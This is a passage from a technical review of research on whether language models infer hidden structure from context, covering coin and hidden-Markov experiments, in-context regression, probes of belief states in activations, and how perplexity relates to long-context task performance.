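The designer of an artificial source knows its hidden states and all its probabilities, and can therefore compute the ideal predictor's loss at every position. Researchers can use this to check how much a model should gain from its context. In the two-coin bag example, the ideal loss on the third flip is 0.408 nats. A model with a loss of 0.41 there is using nearly all the evidence in the first two flips, while a model with a loss of 0.55 fails to use much of it. Researchers can also generate new sequences that no model has stored, so any gain from context must come from inference or from counting and copying.

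### Small networks trained on one source

Riechers and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch on sequences of up to 100 tokens from a range of artificial sources, then averaged their loss at each position over 200,000 sequences per source. After training, the loss was close to the computed curve for every source. On flips of a single biased coin, the loss stayed flat, as expected. On a source that never emits two 1s in a row, it dropped after one token, then levelled off. On another source, whose rules depend on the previous five tokens, it stopped falling after five tokens.

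Without a marker at the start of each sequence, the networks trained on coin flips failed to match the ideal curve even approximately at the first few positions. A model can therefore miss the curve for reasons that have little to do with its ability to infer hidden structure.

A close match doesn't necessarily show that a network tracks the hidden state, either. One of the sources always puts an even number of 1s between two 0s. After a 0 and a single 1, the next symbol must be another 1, but after a 0 and two 1s it can be 0 or 1. The next symbol therefore depends on whether the current run of 1s has odd or even length, and the run can be longer than any fixed window.

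Suppose this source emits 0 or 1 with equal probability whenever both are allowed. The ideal loss then settles at 0.462 nats. The best predictor that uses only the last three symbols has a loss of 0.534 nats. The best one that uses the last nine has a loss of 0.471, so limiting the window to nine symbols raises the average loss by less than 0.01 nats. The difference is much larger after nine 1s in a row, when the nine-symbol predictor's expected loss is 0.562 nats, compared with 0.347 for a predictor that uses the whole run. But such runs are rare, so they barely affect the average.

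Coins provide a stricter test because the ideal loss on one coin depends on which others are in the bag. Riechers and colleagues trained networks on bags with different numbers of coins, with evenly spaced biases, and tested them on flips of the fair coin. With three coins, which land heads with probability 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, the ideal loss on the fair coin's first three flips is 0.693, 0.707 and 0.714 nats. The loss rises while the early flips make the coin look biased, then falls back. The same happens when the bag holds coins of every bias, but the loss rises less with these three because none is strongly biased.

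The trained networks showed this rise and followed the curves computed for their own bags. A network that applied one fixed counting rule would produce the same curve on the fair coin whatever bag it had trained on. These networks must have learned which coins were possible and used that knowledge to interpret the flips.

The example with Mr. Dursley and Mr. Wonka is less informative about how a model predicts the name. Riechers and colleagues trained a transformer on these texts, and its loss on the name was high the first time and low after that, which either copying or inference would produce. They then trained a recurrent network on the same text. It had almost the same final loss at every position and also improved suddenly during training, although they note that its design does not allow induction heads. A sudden improvement in training is therefore not enough to identify an induction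 head. The recurrent network could have carried forward either the identity of the book or just the last name it had read.

### Known rules and new ones

All these tests used sources that the networks had trained on, so they don't show what a network would do with a coin that was not in the bag. If a predictor allowed for only two coins, with biases of 0.9 and 0.1, and was given flips of a coin with a bias of 0.7, it would eventually assign nearly all the probability to the 0.9 coin. Its predictions would stay wrong however many flips it was given.

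Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, studied this question with numbers instead of coins. Each sequence had up to 16 examples, each consisting of a list $x$ of eight numbers followed by a result $y$. The result was a weighted sum of the eight numbers plus noise. The weights $w$ were the hidden structure and stayed the same throughout a sequence. For each training sequence, the researchers drew the weights from a fixed list of $M$ sets, which they called tasks, and generated new examples.

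Two ideal predictors are possible here. One knows the list and averages over the tasks on it, giving task $i$ a weight proportional to

$$\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_j \big(y_j-w^{(i)}\cdot x_j\big)^2\Big)$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise. This is the posterior average from the coin example, and it has the lowest possible loss on the training tasks. The other predictor assumes that the weights could be anything, with small values more likely than large ones. It uses ridge regression, a standard method that balances fitting the examples against keeping the weights small. This is the ideal method for the distribution from which Raventós and colleagues drew the list.

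Researchers often call these the memorising and the generalising predictor, but "memorising" means something different here from what it means in the debate about stored passages. The memorising predictor has stored the possible rules, not the sequences, and must still infer from the context which rule applies. Both predictors therefore perform in-context inference, but they differ in which rules they treat as possible.

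With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformer behaved like the memorising predictor and did badly on new tasks. With more training tasks, it moved towards ridge regression. Raventós and colleagues then varied the number of training sequences per task and found a threshold between $2^{14}$ and $2^{15}$ tasks, or roughly 16,000 and 33,000. Below this threshold, more sequences per task made the model more like the memorising predictor, while above it they made the model more like ridge regression and better on new tasks, even though the memorising predictor would have had a lower training loss.

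The threshold was low considering how many sets of weights are possible. It roughly doubled each time the number of weights doubled, from 8 to 16 to 32, while the number of tasks needed to cover the space of possible weights grows exponentially. So the model could not have been matching each new task to a similar one on its list. Raventós and colleagues checked this by comparing the transformer with a memorising predictor that blurred each stored task by the best possible amount, and the transformer still did better on new tasks.

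In this experiment, a smaller transformer needed fewer different training tasks before it generalised. Its threshold was between $2^{11}$ and $2^{12}$ tasks, and making it wider or deeper raised the threshold.

### When each strategy wins

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, offer an explanation for why a network would generalise when memorising the tasks gives a lower loss. They trained transformers on regression, classification and draws from urns holding several kinds of ball in different proportions. For the urns, the memorising predictor averages over the urns seen in training, while the generalising predictor counts the balls of each kind drawn so far and adds one to each count. With two kinds of ball, this gives the $(k+1)/(n+2)$ rule for coins of every bias.

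Wurgaft and colleagues describe the network's output as a mixture of the two predictors. The log-odds in favour of memorising are

$$\eta=\gamma N^{1-\alpha}\,\Delta L-C$$

where $N$ is the number of training steps, $\Delta L$ is how much lower the memorising predictor's loss is on the training tasks, and $C$ is a penalty for its greater complexity. The complexity grows with the number of tasks, because a memorising predictor has to store them all. Early in training the penalty dominates, so the network generalises. As training continues, the advantage in loss accumulates and the network can switch to memorising.

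The formula gives the number of steps at which the two are equally weighted:

$$N^*=\left(\frac{C}{\gamma\,\Delta L}\right)^{1/(1-\alpha)}$$

Suppose, for example, that $\alpha$ is 0.5 and that adding tasks doubles the penalty and halves the difference in loss. The ratio in brackets becomes 4 times as large, so the switch comes 16 times later. With enough tasks, reaching the switch may take more training than is practical.

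The formula has only three fitted constants, yet it explained an average of 97% of the variance in the regression networks' predictions and did about as well on the urns. Each of its two components is an ideal predictor for some set of tasks, which supports the view that these networks learn to infer. However, Wurgaft and colleagues chose tasks on which two predictors explain most of the behaviour, and a language model could be using many more.

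The two papers disagree about how networks trained on many different tasks change with further training. Raventós and colleagues found that networks above the threshold only became more like ridge regression, even after 2 million training steps with the smaller model. In Wurgaft and colleagues' urn experiments, networks trained on many tasks still drifted slowly towards memorising. On that account, the threshold is the point where the drift becomes too slow to notice. But the tasks were different, so the urn results do not show that the regression networks would eventually have drifted towards memorising too.

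They also disagree about whether to call the generalising strategy Bayesian. Raventós and colleagues call it non-Bayesian because it is not the ideal predictor for the training tasks. Wurgaft and colleagues reply that it is ideal for the wider distribution those tasks were drawn from, and that it can be the rational choice for a learner that prefers simple solutions. Both papers describe the same calculation, so the disagreement is about the choice of prior.

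Wurgaft and colleagues also found that networks with wider MLP layers memorised more, which they attribute to a smaller penalty for complexity. If this holds for language models, a larger model could reach lower perplexity by memorising familiar kinds of document in more detail, without being any better at inferring the rules of an unfamiliar kind.

### Learning an unfamiliar language

Akyürek, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *In-Context Language Learning*, used small artificial languages in which, unlike in the regression and urn tasks, order matters. Each language is generated by a random machine with 4 to 12 states. In each state, the machine picks one of up to four permitted symbols with equal probability, then moves to another state determined by that symbol. The model reads 10 to 20 strings from one language, about 380 symbols in total, and predicts each next symbol. The test languages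 did not appear in training.

The ideal predictor would average over all the languages that could have produced the strings, but nobody knows how to compute this efficiently. Akyürek and colleagues instead compared the models with two standard methods. One counts n-grams in the context, using shorter ones when a long one is too rare, and the other estimates the hidden machine explicitly. Transformers learned the task from much less training data than recurrent and convolutional networks did, and their predictions closely resembled those of the smoothed n-gram method. The transformers also developed attention heads that work like induction heads but match several preceding symbols instead of one.

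This is evidence for counting, but it does not show that the models only count. Suppose a state has come up six times, followed by "a" five times and by "b" once. Simple n-gram counts would make "a" five times as likely as "b". A predictor that had learned how the languages work would give "a" and "b" the same probability, because all the symbols a state permits are equally likely. Predictions in cases like this would distinguish the two methods better than average similarity does.

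For some artificial sources, counting n-grams is close to the best possible method. In *Learning In-context n-grams with Transformers*, Varre, Yüce and Flammarion (2025) trained a model on sequences that each follow newly drawn rules, with each token depending on the three before it. The model's loss fell in steps, staying for a while near the loss of a predictor that counts single tokens in the context, then near that of predictors that count pairs and longer sequences. They also proved for a simplified transformer that the loss is almost flat around these intermediate solutions, so training makes little progress there. A model that resembles a short n-gram counter may therefore just not have finished training.

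### Language models given hidden Markov sequences

The networks described so far were trained on the same kind of problem they were later tested on. Dai, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Learn to Predict Hidden Markov Models In-context*, instead took Qwen and Llama language models already trained on ordinary data and tested them without changing their weights. They gave the language models sequences from 234 artificial hidden Markov models, with 2 to 64 hidden states, and measured how often the most probable next symbol was correct after a language model had read between 4 and 2,048 symbols.

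Dai and colleagues used the Viterbi algorithm, which finds the most likely sequence of hidden states, as their benchmark. They gave it the source's true probabilities, which the language models had to work out from the context. In many settings, the language models' accuracy converged to the benchmark's. Their whole probability distributions also converged in the examples for which Dai and colleagues report them. The language models also did better than n-gram counts and the Baum–Welch algorithm, a standard way to estimate a hidden Markov model from data.

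Convergence depended on how random the source was and on how quickly the influence of its past states faded, a property called mixing. Dai and colleagues measured mixing with a number between 0 and 1, roughly the share of a hidden state's influence that remains after each step. At 0.5, about 0.1% remains after ten steps, but at 0.99 about 90% does. The language models converged reliably when the source was fairly predictable and mixed quickly, but late or not at all when it mixed slowly or was highly random. The number of hidden states made no difference when the randomness stayed the same.

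Inference also matters least when a source mixes fast. Dai and colleagues calculated that, for such sources, a predictor with the true probabilities could come close to the benchmark using only the last symbol. Matching the benchmark there is therefore weak evidence that a model tracks hidden states. Slow-mixing sources with noisy symbols are a better test because the ideal predictor has to combine many symbols to infer the current state.

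In a later paper, *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*, Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026) compared 12 language models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters with the exact ideal predictor on 75 hidden Markov models. The language models' predictions generally approached the ideal as the context grew, but no single known method matched them in every setting. Dai and colleagues ruled out Baum–Welch because it did well after only a few symbols, whereas the language models improved gradually.

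Within 64 symbols of a slow-mixing, noisy source, the language model's predictions came to match those of a method with a short memory. This method predicts the next symbol by adding up a separate contribution from each of the last few symbols, and it keeps adjusting these contributions to fit the sequence so far. It needs less data than a table of n-grams because it has fewer values to estimate. With four possible symbols and a window of four, it has 16 contributions to estimate for each possible next symbol, while the table has 256 entries to fill.

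Dai and colleagues conclude that language models do not do ideal inference on these sequences but use approximations with a limited window, even where a longer memory would lower the loss. They base this partly on experiments inside one model with 1.7 billion parameters. Their conclusion is compatible with the near-ideal accuracy in the earlier paper, because a short window can come very close to the ideal on average, as in the example with runs of 1s.

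Models of different sizes approached the ideal similarly, although OLMo-2-1B did less well. If a model with 0.6 billion parameters can already predict these sequences well, this ability cannot explain much of larger models' advantage on ordinary text.

### The martingale test

A language model has no stated prior, so there is no single ideal predictor to compare it with. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, used a test that does not depend on the prior. Let $h_n$ be the probability that a predictor gives to heads after $n$ flips. Let $h_{n+1}^{H}$ and $h_{n+1}^{T}$ be its next prediction if the following flip is heads or tails. A Bayesian predictor that takes all the flips to come from one coin must satisfy

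$$h_n\,h_{n+1}^{H}+(1-h_n)\,h_{n+1}^{T}=P(x_{n+2}=\text{heads}\mid x_{1:n})=h_n$$

The first equality follows from the rules of probability. The second holds because flips of the same coin are interchangeable, so the predictor must give the next two flips the same probability of heads before either is observed. Its prediction should therefore stay the same on average under its own probabilities. A quantity with this property is called a martingale.

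After one head, the rule $(k+1)/(n+2)$ gives heads a probability of 2/3. The next flip raises this to 3/4 with probability 2/3 or lowers it to 1/2 with probability 1/3, so the average is again 2/3. A predictor that always gives a probability of 0.7 to the symbol it has just seen fails the test. After a head, it gives heads a probability of 0.7, but the average probability it gives heads one flip later is $0.7\times0.7+0.3\times0.3=0.58$.

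Falck and colleagues found violations of this property in language models and concluded that in-context learning is not Bayesian. The violations show that the models did not treat the data as interchangeable. A Bayesian would have treated it that way if certain that the order didn't matter. But the predictor that fails in the example above is ideal for a source that repeats its last symbol 70% of the time. Order matters in almost all text, so a good predictor of text should allow for the possibility that it also matters in a list of coin flips. A predictor that always gives heads a probability of 0.5 passes the test, so passing is not strong evidence of inference either.

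Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) reached a more favourable conclusion in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*. They found that language models often start with a biased expectation about a coin but update it broadly as Bayes' rule requires, so most of the error comes from the prior. This does not fully answer Falck and colleagues, because the martingale equation holds for any prior, however biased. The two findings are compatible if the updates are about the right size but depend somewhat on the order of the flips.

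### From small sources to natural text

The networks trained from scratch show that next-token training can produce nearly ideal inference when the source is simple and there are plenty of examples. Neither condition holds for natural text. Raventós and colleagues point out that it is unclear how to divide a large text corpus into tasks or measure how varied they are, so nobody can tell whether a language model is above or below their threshold for task variety.

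The experiments on pretrained models are more relevant, because they use the same kind of model whose perplexity is in question. But their sequences have very few distinct symbols, which makes counting unusually effective. With 8 symbols, each of the 64 possible pairs occurs about 32 times on average in a sequence of 2,048 tokens. In natural text of that length, most of the vocabulary never appears. A model that relies on counts for hidden Markov sequences would need another method to make "simmer" more likely before a recipe has used it. The finding that models use a short window on artificial sequences therefore does not show that they do the same with topics or genres.

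Tests on animal behaviour give some idea of how the ability transfers to real data. Dai and colleagues (2025) had a language model predict the choices of seven mice in a visual task. After more than 1,000 trials of context, it was right 86.2% of the time, compared with 82.2% for a hidden Markov model neuroscientists built for this task. On a harder task, in which rats had to keep learning which side gave a reward, extra context barely helped, and the language model did much worse than a specialised model.

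Akyürek and colleagues gave a 340-million-parameter transformer heads that match n-grams in the context, and trained it on ordinary text. The heads lowered perplexity by up to 6.7%, or about 0.07 nats. The standard transformer had evidently not learned to use all the repetition in its context, so at this size some of the remaining benefit from context came from better counting.

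## Whether the inferred structure can be found inside the model

Two networks can have the same loss on every token and still make their predictions in different ways. To find out how a network makes its predictions, researchers look at its activations, the numbers it computes as it processes a text. If the network infers hidden structure, its activations should contain something that corresponds to that structure and changes with the evidence.

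### Reading a belief from the activations

The standard tool is a linear probe, a formula that researchers fit to a trained network's activations without changing the network. They use it to test whether the activations at each position in a text contain the belief state, which is the probability of each hidden state given the tokens so far. They run many texts through the network, record the activations $a$ and calculate the correct belief state $b$ at each position. They then choose the weights $W$ and constants $c$ that bring $Wa+c$ as close as possible to $b$, and test the formula on new texts. The probe can only add up multiples of the activations, so it can't do much of the inference itself.

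*Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) used this method on a small transformer trained for the study on a source called Mess3. The source has three hidden states, which most often emit A, B and C respectively. At each step, the source stays in its state with probability 0.9 or moves to each of the other two with probability 0.05. It then emits the most likely symbol for the state it is now in with probability 0.85, or each of the other two symbols with probability 0.075.

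An ideal predictor starts with equal belief in all three states. When it reads a symbol $x$, it updates its belief $b$ to

$$b' = \frac{b\,T^{(x)}}{b\,T^{(x)}\mathbf{1}}$$

where the entry in row $i$ and column $j$ of $T^{(x)}$ is the probability that the source moves from state $i$ to state $j$ and emits $x$. The denominator makes the new probabilities add up to one. The first few updates give these beliefs:

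| Symbols read | State 1 (favours A) | State 2 (favours B) | State 3 (favours C) | Probability that A comes next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| A | 0.85 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.67 |
| AA | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.76 |
| AB | 0.36 | 0.59 | 0.05 | 0.35 |
| BA | 0.59 | 0.36 | 0.05 | 0.50 |

AB and BA lead to different beliefs about the current state because the more recent letter is better evidence of it, but a tally of letters would be the same for both.

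Since the three probabilities add up to one, each belief is a point in a triangle. The centre means that all three states are equally likely, and each corner means certainty about one state. The beliefs for all possible sequences form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales, because the same three updates apply at every step.

The transformer read sequences of up to 10 symbols, and its training included no information about the hidden states. When Shai and colleagues fitted a probe to its final layer, the recovered points formed a close copy of the fractal. The probe worked nearly as well when they fitted it to 20% of the data and tested it on the other 80%. When they randomly reassigned the beliefs among the sequences, the probe put every point near the centre, so the method doesn't produce fractals from arbitrary activations. The probe's error also fell as the transformer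 trained.

### Beliefs that the next token does not reveal

Mess3 has a weakness as a test, because its next-symbol probabilities determine the belief over hidden states. The probability that A comes next is $0.114+0.659\,b_1$, where $b_1$ is the belief in state 1, and the same formula holds for B and C with $b_2$ and $b_3$. Any network that predicts Mess3 well must therefore have the information needed to calculate the belief, even if it never represents the states as such.

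Shai and colleagues therefore also tested a source called RRXOR, which repeatedly emits two random bits followed by a 1 if they differ or a 0 if they match. Suppose a predictor knows that a cycle has just begun. After the first bit, its next-token prediction should be the same whether that bit was 0 or 1, because the second bit is random. But if the second bit is 1, the third must be 1 when the first was 0, and 0 when the first was 1. A predictor that had lost track of the first bit would therefore predict the third less accurately.

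RRXOR has 36 distinct belief states, many of which give the same probabilities for the next token. Shai and colleagues measured the distances between the transformer's representations of these states. Distances between the true belief states explained 95% of the variation in the measured distances, while differences in next-token probabilities explained only 31%. This is better evidence than the Mess3 triangle that a network can represent more than its next prediction.

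The probe could not recover the RRXOR beliefs well from any single layer. It succeeded only when Shai and colleagues combined the activations from all layers, which also gave it more inputs. They note that a hand-built transformer solves RRXOR perfectly without representing the beliefs in a form that a linear probe can read. Good prediction therefore does not require a linearly readable representation of the beliefs, although ordinary training produced one here.

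### Summaries and mixtures

Zhang, Li and Griffiths (2024), in *What Should Embeddings Embed?*, asked more generally what a network's activations need to contain. They used the idea of a predictive sufficient statistic, a summary $s$ of the text so far that predicts the next token as well as the whole text does:

$$p(x_{n+1}\mid x_{1:n}) = p(x_{n+1}\mid s(x_{1:n}))$$

For a coin with unknown bias, the tally of heads and tails contains all the information from past flips that helps predict later ones. For a hidden Markov model, the probabilities of the possible next hidden states, given the outputs so far, are enough to predict later outputs equally well as the full history.

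In small transformers trained on hidden Markov sequences, a probe recovered the belief about the next state with 90.8% accuracy. After the network read one more token, that belief was out of date, and the probe recovered it with only 66.6% accuracy, compared with 86.5% for the updated belief. The network apparently kept the information useful for later predictions and discarded some of the rest.

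Zhang and colleagues also checked whether the networks were just storing their input. In one test, each sequence consisted of numbers drawn from a bell curve with its own mean and spread. A probe of the activations at the tenth number recovered the mean and spread of the first ten numbers well. It recovered the tenth number perfectly, but the other nine only roughly. The activations at that position therefore held a summary of the numbers rather than a full list, although a transformer can still use information from the earlier positions.

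A summary can be much simpler than a belief state. In another test, the source picked one of 784 rectangles and then drew random points inside it. After 50 points, a probe identified the rectangle with 99.5% accuracy when the possible rectangles had evenly spaced sides. But the smallest and largest coordinates in each direction contain everything the 50 points reveal about the rectangle. A network could keep only these four numbers, which are enough to work out all 784 probabilities, without computing the probabilities themselves. As with the tally of coin flips, a probe therefore can't show whether the network is inferring or only keeping a summary.

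To predict ordinary documents, a predictor must work out both what kind of text it is reading and where it is within that text. Ray, Riechers and Shai tested this combination with sequences that each came from one of two versions of Mess3, which had different probabilities. The ideal predictor's belief covers six hidden states, three for each version. If it is 80% sure of the first version, and would give that version's states probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 if it were certain, it gives them 0.40, 0.24 and 0.16. The other three states share the remaining 0.20. As evidence against one version builds up, the triangle of beliefs about that version's states shrinks towards a single point.

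A linear probe recovered this structure from new sequences with an $R^2$ of about 0.985, where 1 is a perfect fit. The next-token probabilities alone can't account for this, because three probabilities that add up to one have only two free values, while the full belief has five. But the same kind of probe reached about 0.45 in an untrained network. Even random weights mix the input in ways a probe can use, so a moderately successful probe is weak evidence of learning. Ray and colleagues report that the structure appeared most cleanly when the network's initial weights were small.

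### Whether the representation improves as loss falls

If lower loss comes from better inference, the belief state should become more accurate as the loss falls. Farrugia-Roberts (2026), in *Structure and Scale in Simplicial Sequence Modelling*, tested this by training 16 transformers on Mess3 for 10 million steps each. He compared the probe's error with the excess loss, which is the network's loss minus that of the ideal predictor. Both fell smoothly, roughly as power laws.

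In a single run of 100 million steps, the probe's error eventually rose again and then began to level off. Farrugia-Roberts suggests that a transformer of limited size cannot represent the ideal belief exactly, so it settles on a nearby representation and may pass closer to the ideal on the way. Suppose the ideal value of one internal number is 0.3, but the number falls gradually from 1.0 and settles at 0.2. Its error drops to zero as it passes 0.3, then rises to 0.1 and stays there. But a simple version of this account did not match the measured curve in detail.

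These results show that loss and probe error can fall together during training, but not that one causes the other. They also don't test the effect of model size, because every network had about 142,000 parameters. Using Mess3 also makes the correlation less informative, because a network that gives better next-symbol probabilities on this source necessarily has better information about the belief. Shai and colleagues found a similar relationship on RRXOR, where next-symbol probabilities do not determine the belief, so this link cannot explain the relationship on both sources.

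### Information that a network may not use

A probe can find information that plays no part in the network's predictions. *Predictive Latents for Autoregressive Language Models* (Hong, 2026) gives a mathematical example in which a network's internal state has two parts. One part contains everything needed to predict the next token, and the output depends only on that part. The other part can vary freely without changing the loss. If this second part contained the age of the text's author, a probe could read the age even though it didn't affect the output.

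Hong also shows that the loss does not determine how a network arranges its information. Researchers could stretch or rotate the activations and adjust the final layer to compensate without changing any prediction. So a recognisable shape in the activations, such as a triangle, is not enough to show how the network predicts. To learn whether the network uses the information, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the predictions change as expected. Shai and colleagues state that they did not directly test whether their networks used the beliefs to perform Bayesian updates.

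### A map of words in a pretrained model

In *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) did try changing the activations of Llama-3.1-8B. They placed 16 common words, such as "apple" and "sand", at random on a four-by-four grid. The model then read a sequence that moved at random from each word to a neighbour on the grid, and had to predict a valid next word. Nothing in its training linked the words in this way.

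Park and colleagues averaged the activations for each word and plotted the averages along the two directions in which they differed most, the first two principal components. After enough context, the plot looked like the grid. The activations of neighbouring words came closest together shortly before accuracy began to rise quickly. They took this as evidence that the model first learned the grid's structure and then used it to predict. When they used the days of the week in a new order, the usual weekly circle stayed in the first two components and the new circle appeared in the third and fourth.

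They considered whether the model was just copying, and compared its accuracy with that of a rule that always succeeds once the current word has appeared before. On a ring of 50 words, they calculated the chance that a given word has appeared among $l$ earlier ones as $1-(49/50)^l$, which is 64% after 50 words. The model's accuracy instead rose slowly and then faster, and a version of the rule that needed two earlier appearances did not fit either. However, both rules assume that copying works perfectly once it starts. A model that becomes more likely to copy as repetition increases could also improve slowly at first.

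Park and colleagues changed the first two or three components of the current word's activations to match those of another word. If these components encode the word's place on the grid, the model should predict a neighbour of the other word. The table shows how often its top prediction was such a neighbour.

| Change to the activations | Ring | Grid |
|---|---|---|
| Match two components | 61% | 57% |
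| Match three components | 77% | 68% |
| No change | 20% | 17% |
| Random change | 17% | 16% |

The components clearly affect the predictions. Park and colleagues call the test preliminary and say that it does not fully explain how the model performs the task. The test also does not rule out copying. Making "apple" look more like "sand" might lead the model to look up what followed "sand" earlier, without using a map of the whole grid.

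A later reanalysis argued that the model was copying in this way. An induction head that repeats whatever followed "apple" last time always gives a valid answer, because successive words are always neighbours. The reanalysis tested this on the same model by switching off the heads that copied most strongly, out of 1,024 in total. Switching off the top 4 induction heads lowered accuracy, and switching off the top 32 lowered it much further, although it still improved with context. Switching off 32 other heads at random had a minor effect.

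Switching off the 32 induction heads made the model's predictions much worse, but the grid was still visible in the activations. Having the grid in the activations was therefore not enough for good performance. Switching off the previous-token heads disrupted the grid and stopped accuracy from improving with context.

The reanalysis suggests that the grid is a by-product of these previous-token heads. They add information about the preceding word to the current word's activations, and the preceding word is always a neighbour. The average activations for "apple" therefore include a little information about each of its neighbours. A simulation with 16 random lists of numbers supports this. The lists showed no pattern before mixing, but mixing each one once with its neighbours' lists made a grid appear in the plot.

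This account doesn't explain why the grid becomes clear only after many tokens, when previous-token heads work from the start of the text. The experiments also can't show that the grid is useless, because removing the previous-token heads damaged both the grid and the copying circuit, and either could have caused the loss of accuracy. A fairer test would leave one link between neighbours out of the sequence. A model that had inferred the grid could still predict the missing link from the words around it, but copying pairs would not be enough.

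*Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) uses the same kind of task and also finds that activations increasingly match the hidden layout as the context grows, though in some combinations of model and layout the match later worsens. The paper's main finding is that models have difficulty using this layout for other tasks. This finding and the reanalysis make Park and colleagues' result weak evidence that models build a map in order to predict, although the model clearly picked up relationships between words from the context.

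### Traits of real authors

Nobody can calculate the correct belief state for ordinary text, but researchers can check whether a model identifies known facts about an author. In one experiment, GPT-3.5-turbo read about 300 words from essays that users of the dating site OKCupid wrote in 2012, then answered questions about the author. It identified the author's gender correctly 86% of the time. It also did much better on education and ethnicity than a baseline that always gave the population's overall proportions. It did no better than that baseline on sexual orientation or on whether the author was over 30.

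Dating profiles often describe their writers, so the model may have relied on direct or nearly direct statements, such as a mention of a husband. The profiles were also old enough that they could have been in its training data. On school essays too recent to have been in that data, the model identified the writer's gender with 80% accuracy. Essays on set topics reveal less about their writers, so this result is better evidence that the model can use indirect clues, although it doesn't rule out explicit mentions.

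A version of GPT-4 did not score significantly better than GPT-3.5 on these questions. If larger models had lower loss because they inferred much more about authors, one might expect GPT-4 to have scored higher. But developers adjust such models after training to avoid stereotyped judgements, and this adjustment may have hidden a difference.

Inference about an author can also depend on memory. In an informal test, the GPT-4 base model named Gwern Branwen, with 92% confidence, as the author of a 300-word comment. Branwen has published a lot online, so the model had probably learned his style and interests from other texts, which it could not do for an unknown writer.

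A model that can answer a question about an author also may not have used the answer to predict the author's words. A transformer can look back over the whole essay once it reads the question, so it might work out the author's gender only then.

Loss could provide a more direct test. Researchers could measure a model's loss on a passage preceded by other text by the same author, and again with the passage preceded by someone else's text on the same subject. If the loss were lower after the same author's text, the model would be using something specific to the author. To rule out copying, researchers would have to score only words and phrases that the earlier text did not contain.

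## Whether lower loss means a better grasp of the text

If loss falls because a model infers hidden structure, models with lower loss should do better on tasks that need that structure, such as answering questions about a story or working out a task from a few examples. Researchers who compared loss with performance on such tasks often found little connection.

### Perplexity and tasks on long texts

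*Can Perplexity Reflect Large Language Model's Ability in Long Text Understanding?* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) compares three models that can read more than 100,000 tokens. The researchers measured loss on 50 books in chunks of 76,000 tokens, then tested the models on meeting summaries, questions about stories and a retrieval task. In the retrieval task, the model read 3,200 sentences that each gave the name of one person's cat, then had to recall one of the names. The summary and question scores, out of 100, measure overlap with reference answers.

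| Model | Loss on books (nats) | Summaries | Questions | Cat's name correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YARN | 1.878 | 19.8 | 16.8 | 6.5% |
| LongLoRA | 2.002 | 21.5 | 18.4 | 48.5% |
| Yi | 2.069 | 20.5 | 14.5 | 38% |

YARN had the lowest loss but did worst on two of the three tasks, while LongLoRA did best on all three. Three models are too few to establish that loss and performance are unrelated, and Yi's loss per token is hard to compare because its tokenizer differs from Llama 2's. But the results show that a model can have clearly lower loss on long books and still be much worse at finding a fact in a long text.

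Hu and colleagues suspected that loss on books mostly reflects the use of nearby text. They tested this by scoring the same books with Llama 2, giving it only the previous 4,000 tokens. Its loss was 1.935 nats, lower than the losses of LongLoRA and Yi, which were given far more context.

The differences between models are also larger than the benefit of distant text. In "What Kinds of Tokens Benefit from Distant Text?", Yi's loss on books fell by 0.09 nats as its context grew from 2,000 to 64,000 tokens. In the table, YARN's loss is 0.19 nats lower than Yi's. Ranking models by total loss therefore mainly compares how well they predict text in general, and gives little evidence of whether the fall in loss with context comes from inference.

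### Scoring only the tokens that need distant text

A hidden fact, like the culprit's identity in the detective novel, may matter to very few tokens. If one model can solve the crime and another can't, but the second predicts every other token 0.01 nats better, the second has the lower perplexity.

*What is Wrong with Perplexity for Long-context Language Modeling?* (Fang, Wang et al., 2024) showed this effect on a task where a model must find a number in a long list. Most of the answer repeats the wording of the question, and only the number depends on distant text. As the length of the list varied, perplexity on the number closely tracked accuracy, while perplexity on the other tokens was almost unrelated to it. The link between accuracy and perplexity on the number is unsurprising, since a model that gives the right number a high probability will usually answer correctly.

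Ordinary text doesn't come with the important tokens marked, so Fang and colleagues found them by context-length probing with a separate evaluator model. The short context is the last $K$ tokens, where $K$ might be 64. If $p_0$ is the evaluator's probability, the long-short difference is

$$\text{LSD}_i=\ln p_0(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})-\ln p_0(x_i\mid x_{i-K},\dots,x_{i-1})$$

A difference of 2 means the full context makes the token about 7.4 times as likely. In government reports, fewer than 10% of tokens had a difference above 2, and most had a difference below 0.5.

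Some tokens have a large difference but remain hard to predict even with the full context. Fang and colleagues exclude these by also requiring the first term, $\ln p_0(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$, to be above a threshold. On the number-finding task, the difference alone separated answer tokens from other tokens with 85.6% accuracy, and both conditions together with 98.2%. Their measure, LongPPL, is the perplexity of the model under test on the set $S$ of tokens that meet both conditions:

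$$\text{LongPPL}=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i\in S}\ln p(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})\right)$$

Ordinary perplexity on government reports was almost uncorrelated with models' scores on LongBench, a collection of long-text tasks. LongPPL, which measures loss only on the selected tokens, had a correlation of −0.96 on the same reports, so models with lower loss on those tokens tended to score higher.

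This is good evidence that an average over all tokens hides differences in how well models use distant text. It is weaker evidence for inference, because the selection favours tokens that a model can look up and copy. In the earlier recipe example, identifying the kind of document reduced the loss on "flour" by only 0.7 nats, so a threshold of 2 would exclude that token. Inference that makes many words slightly more likely would barely affect LongPPL, while a copied name or number could easily meet both conditions.

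LongPPL's advantage also depends on the task. *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2026) compared ways of writing out reasoning in short texts and found that ordinary perplexity was the better predictor, with a rank correlation of 0.82, compared with 0.60 and 0.62 for two versions of LongPPL. Ordinary perplexity can therefore be informative when a task doesn't depend on distant text.

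### Wrong answers with almost no loss

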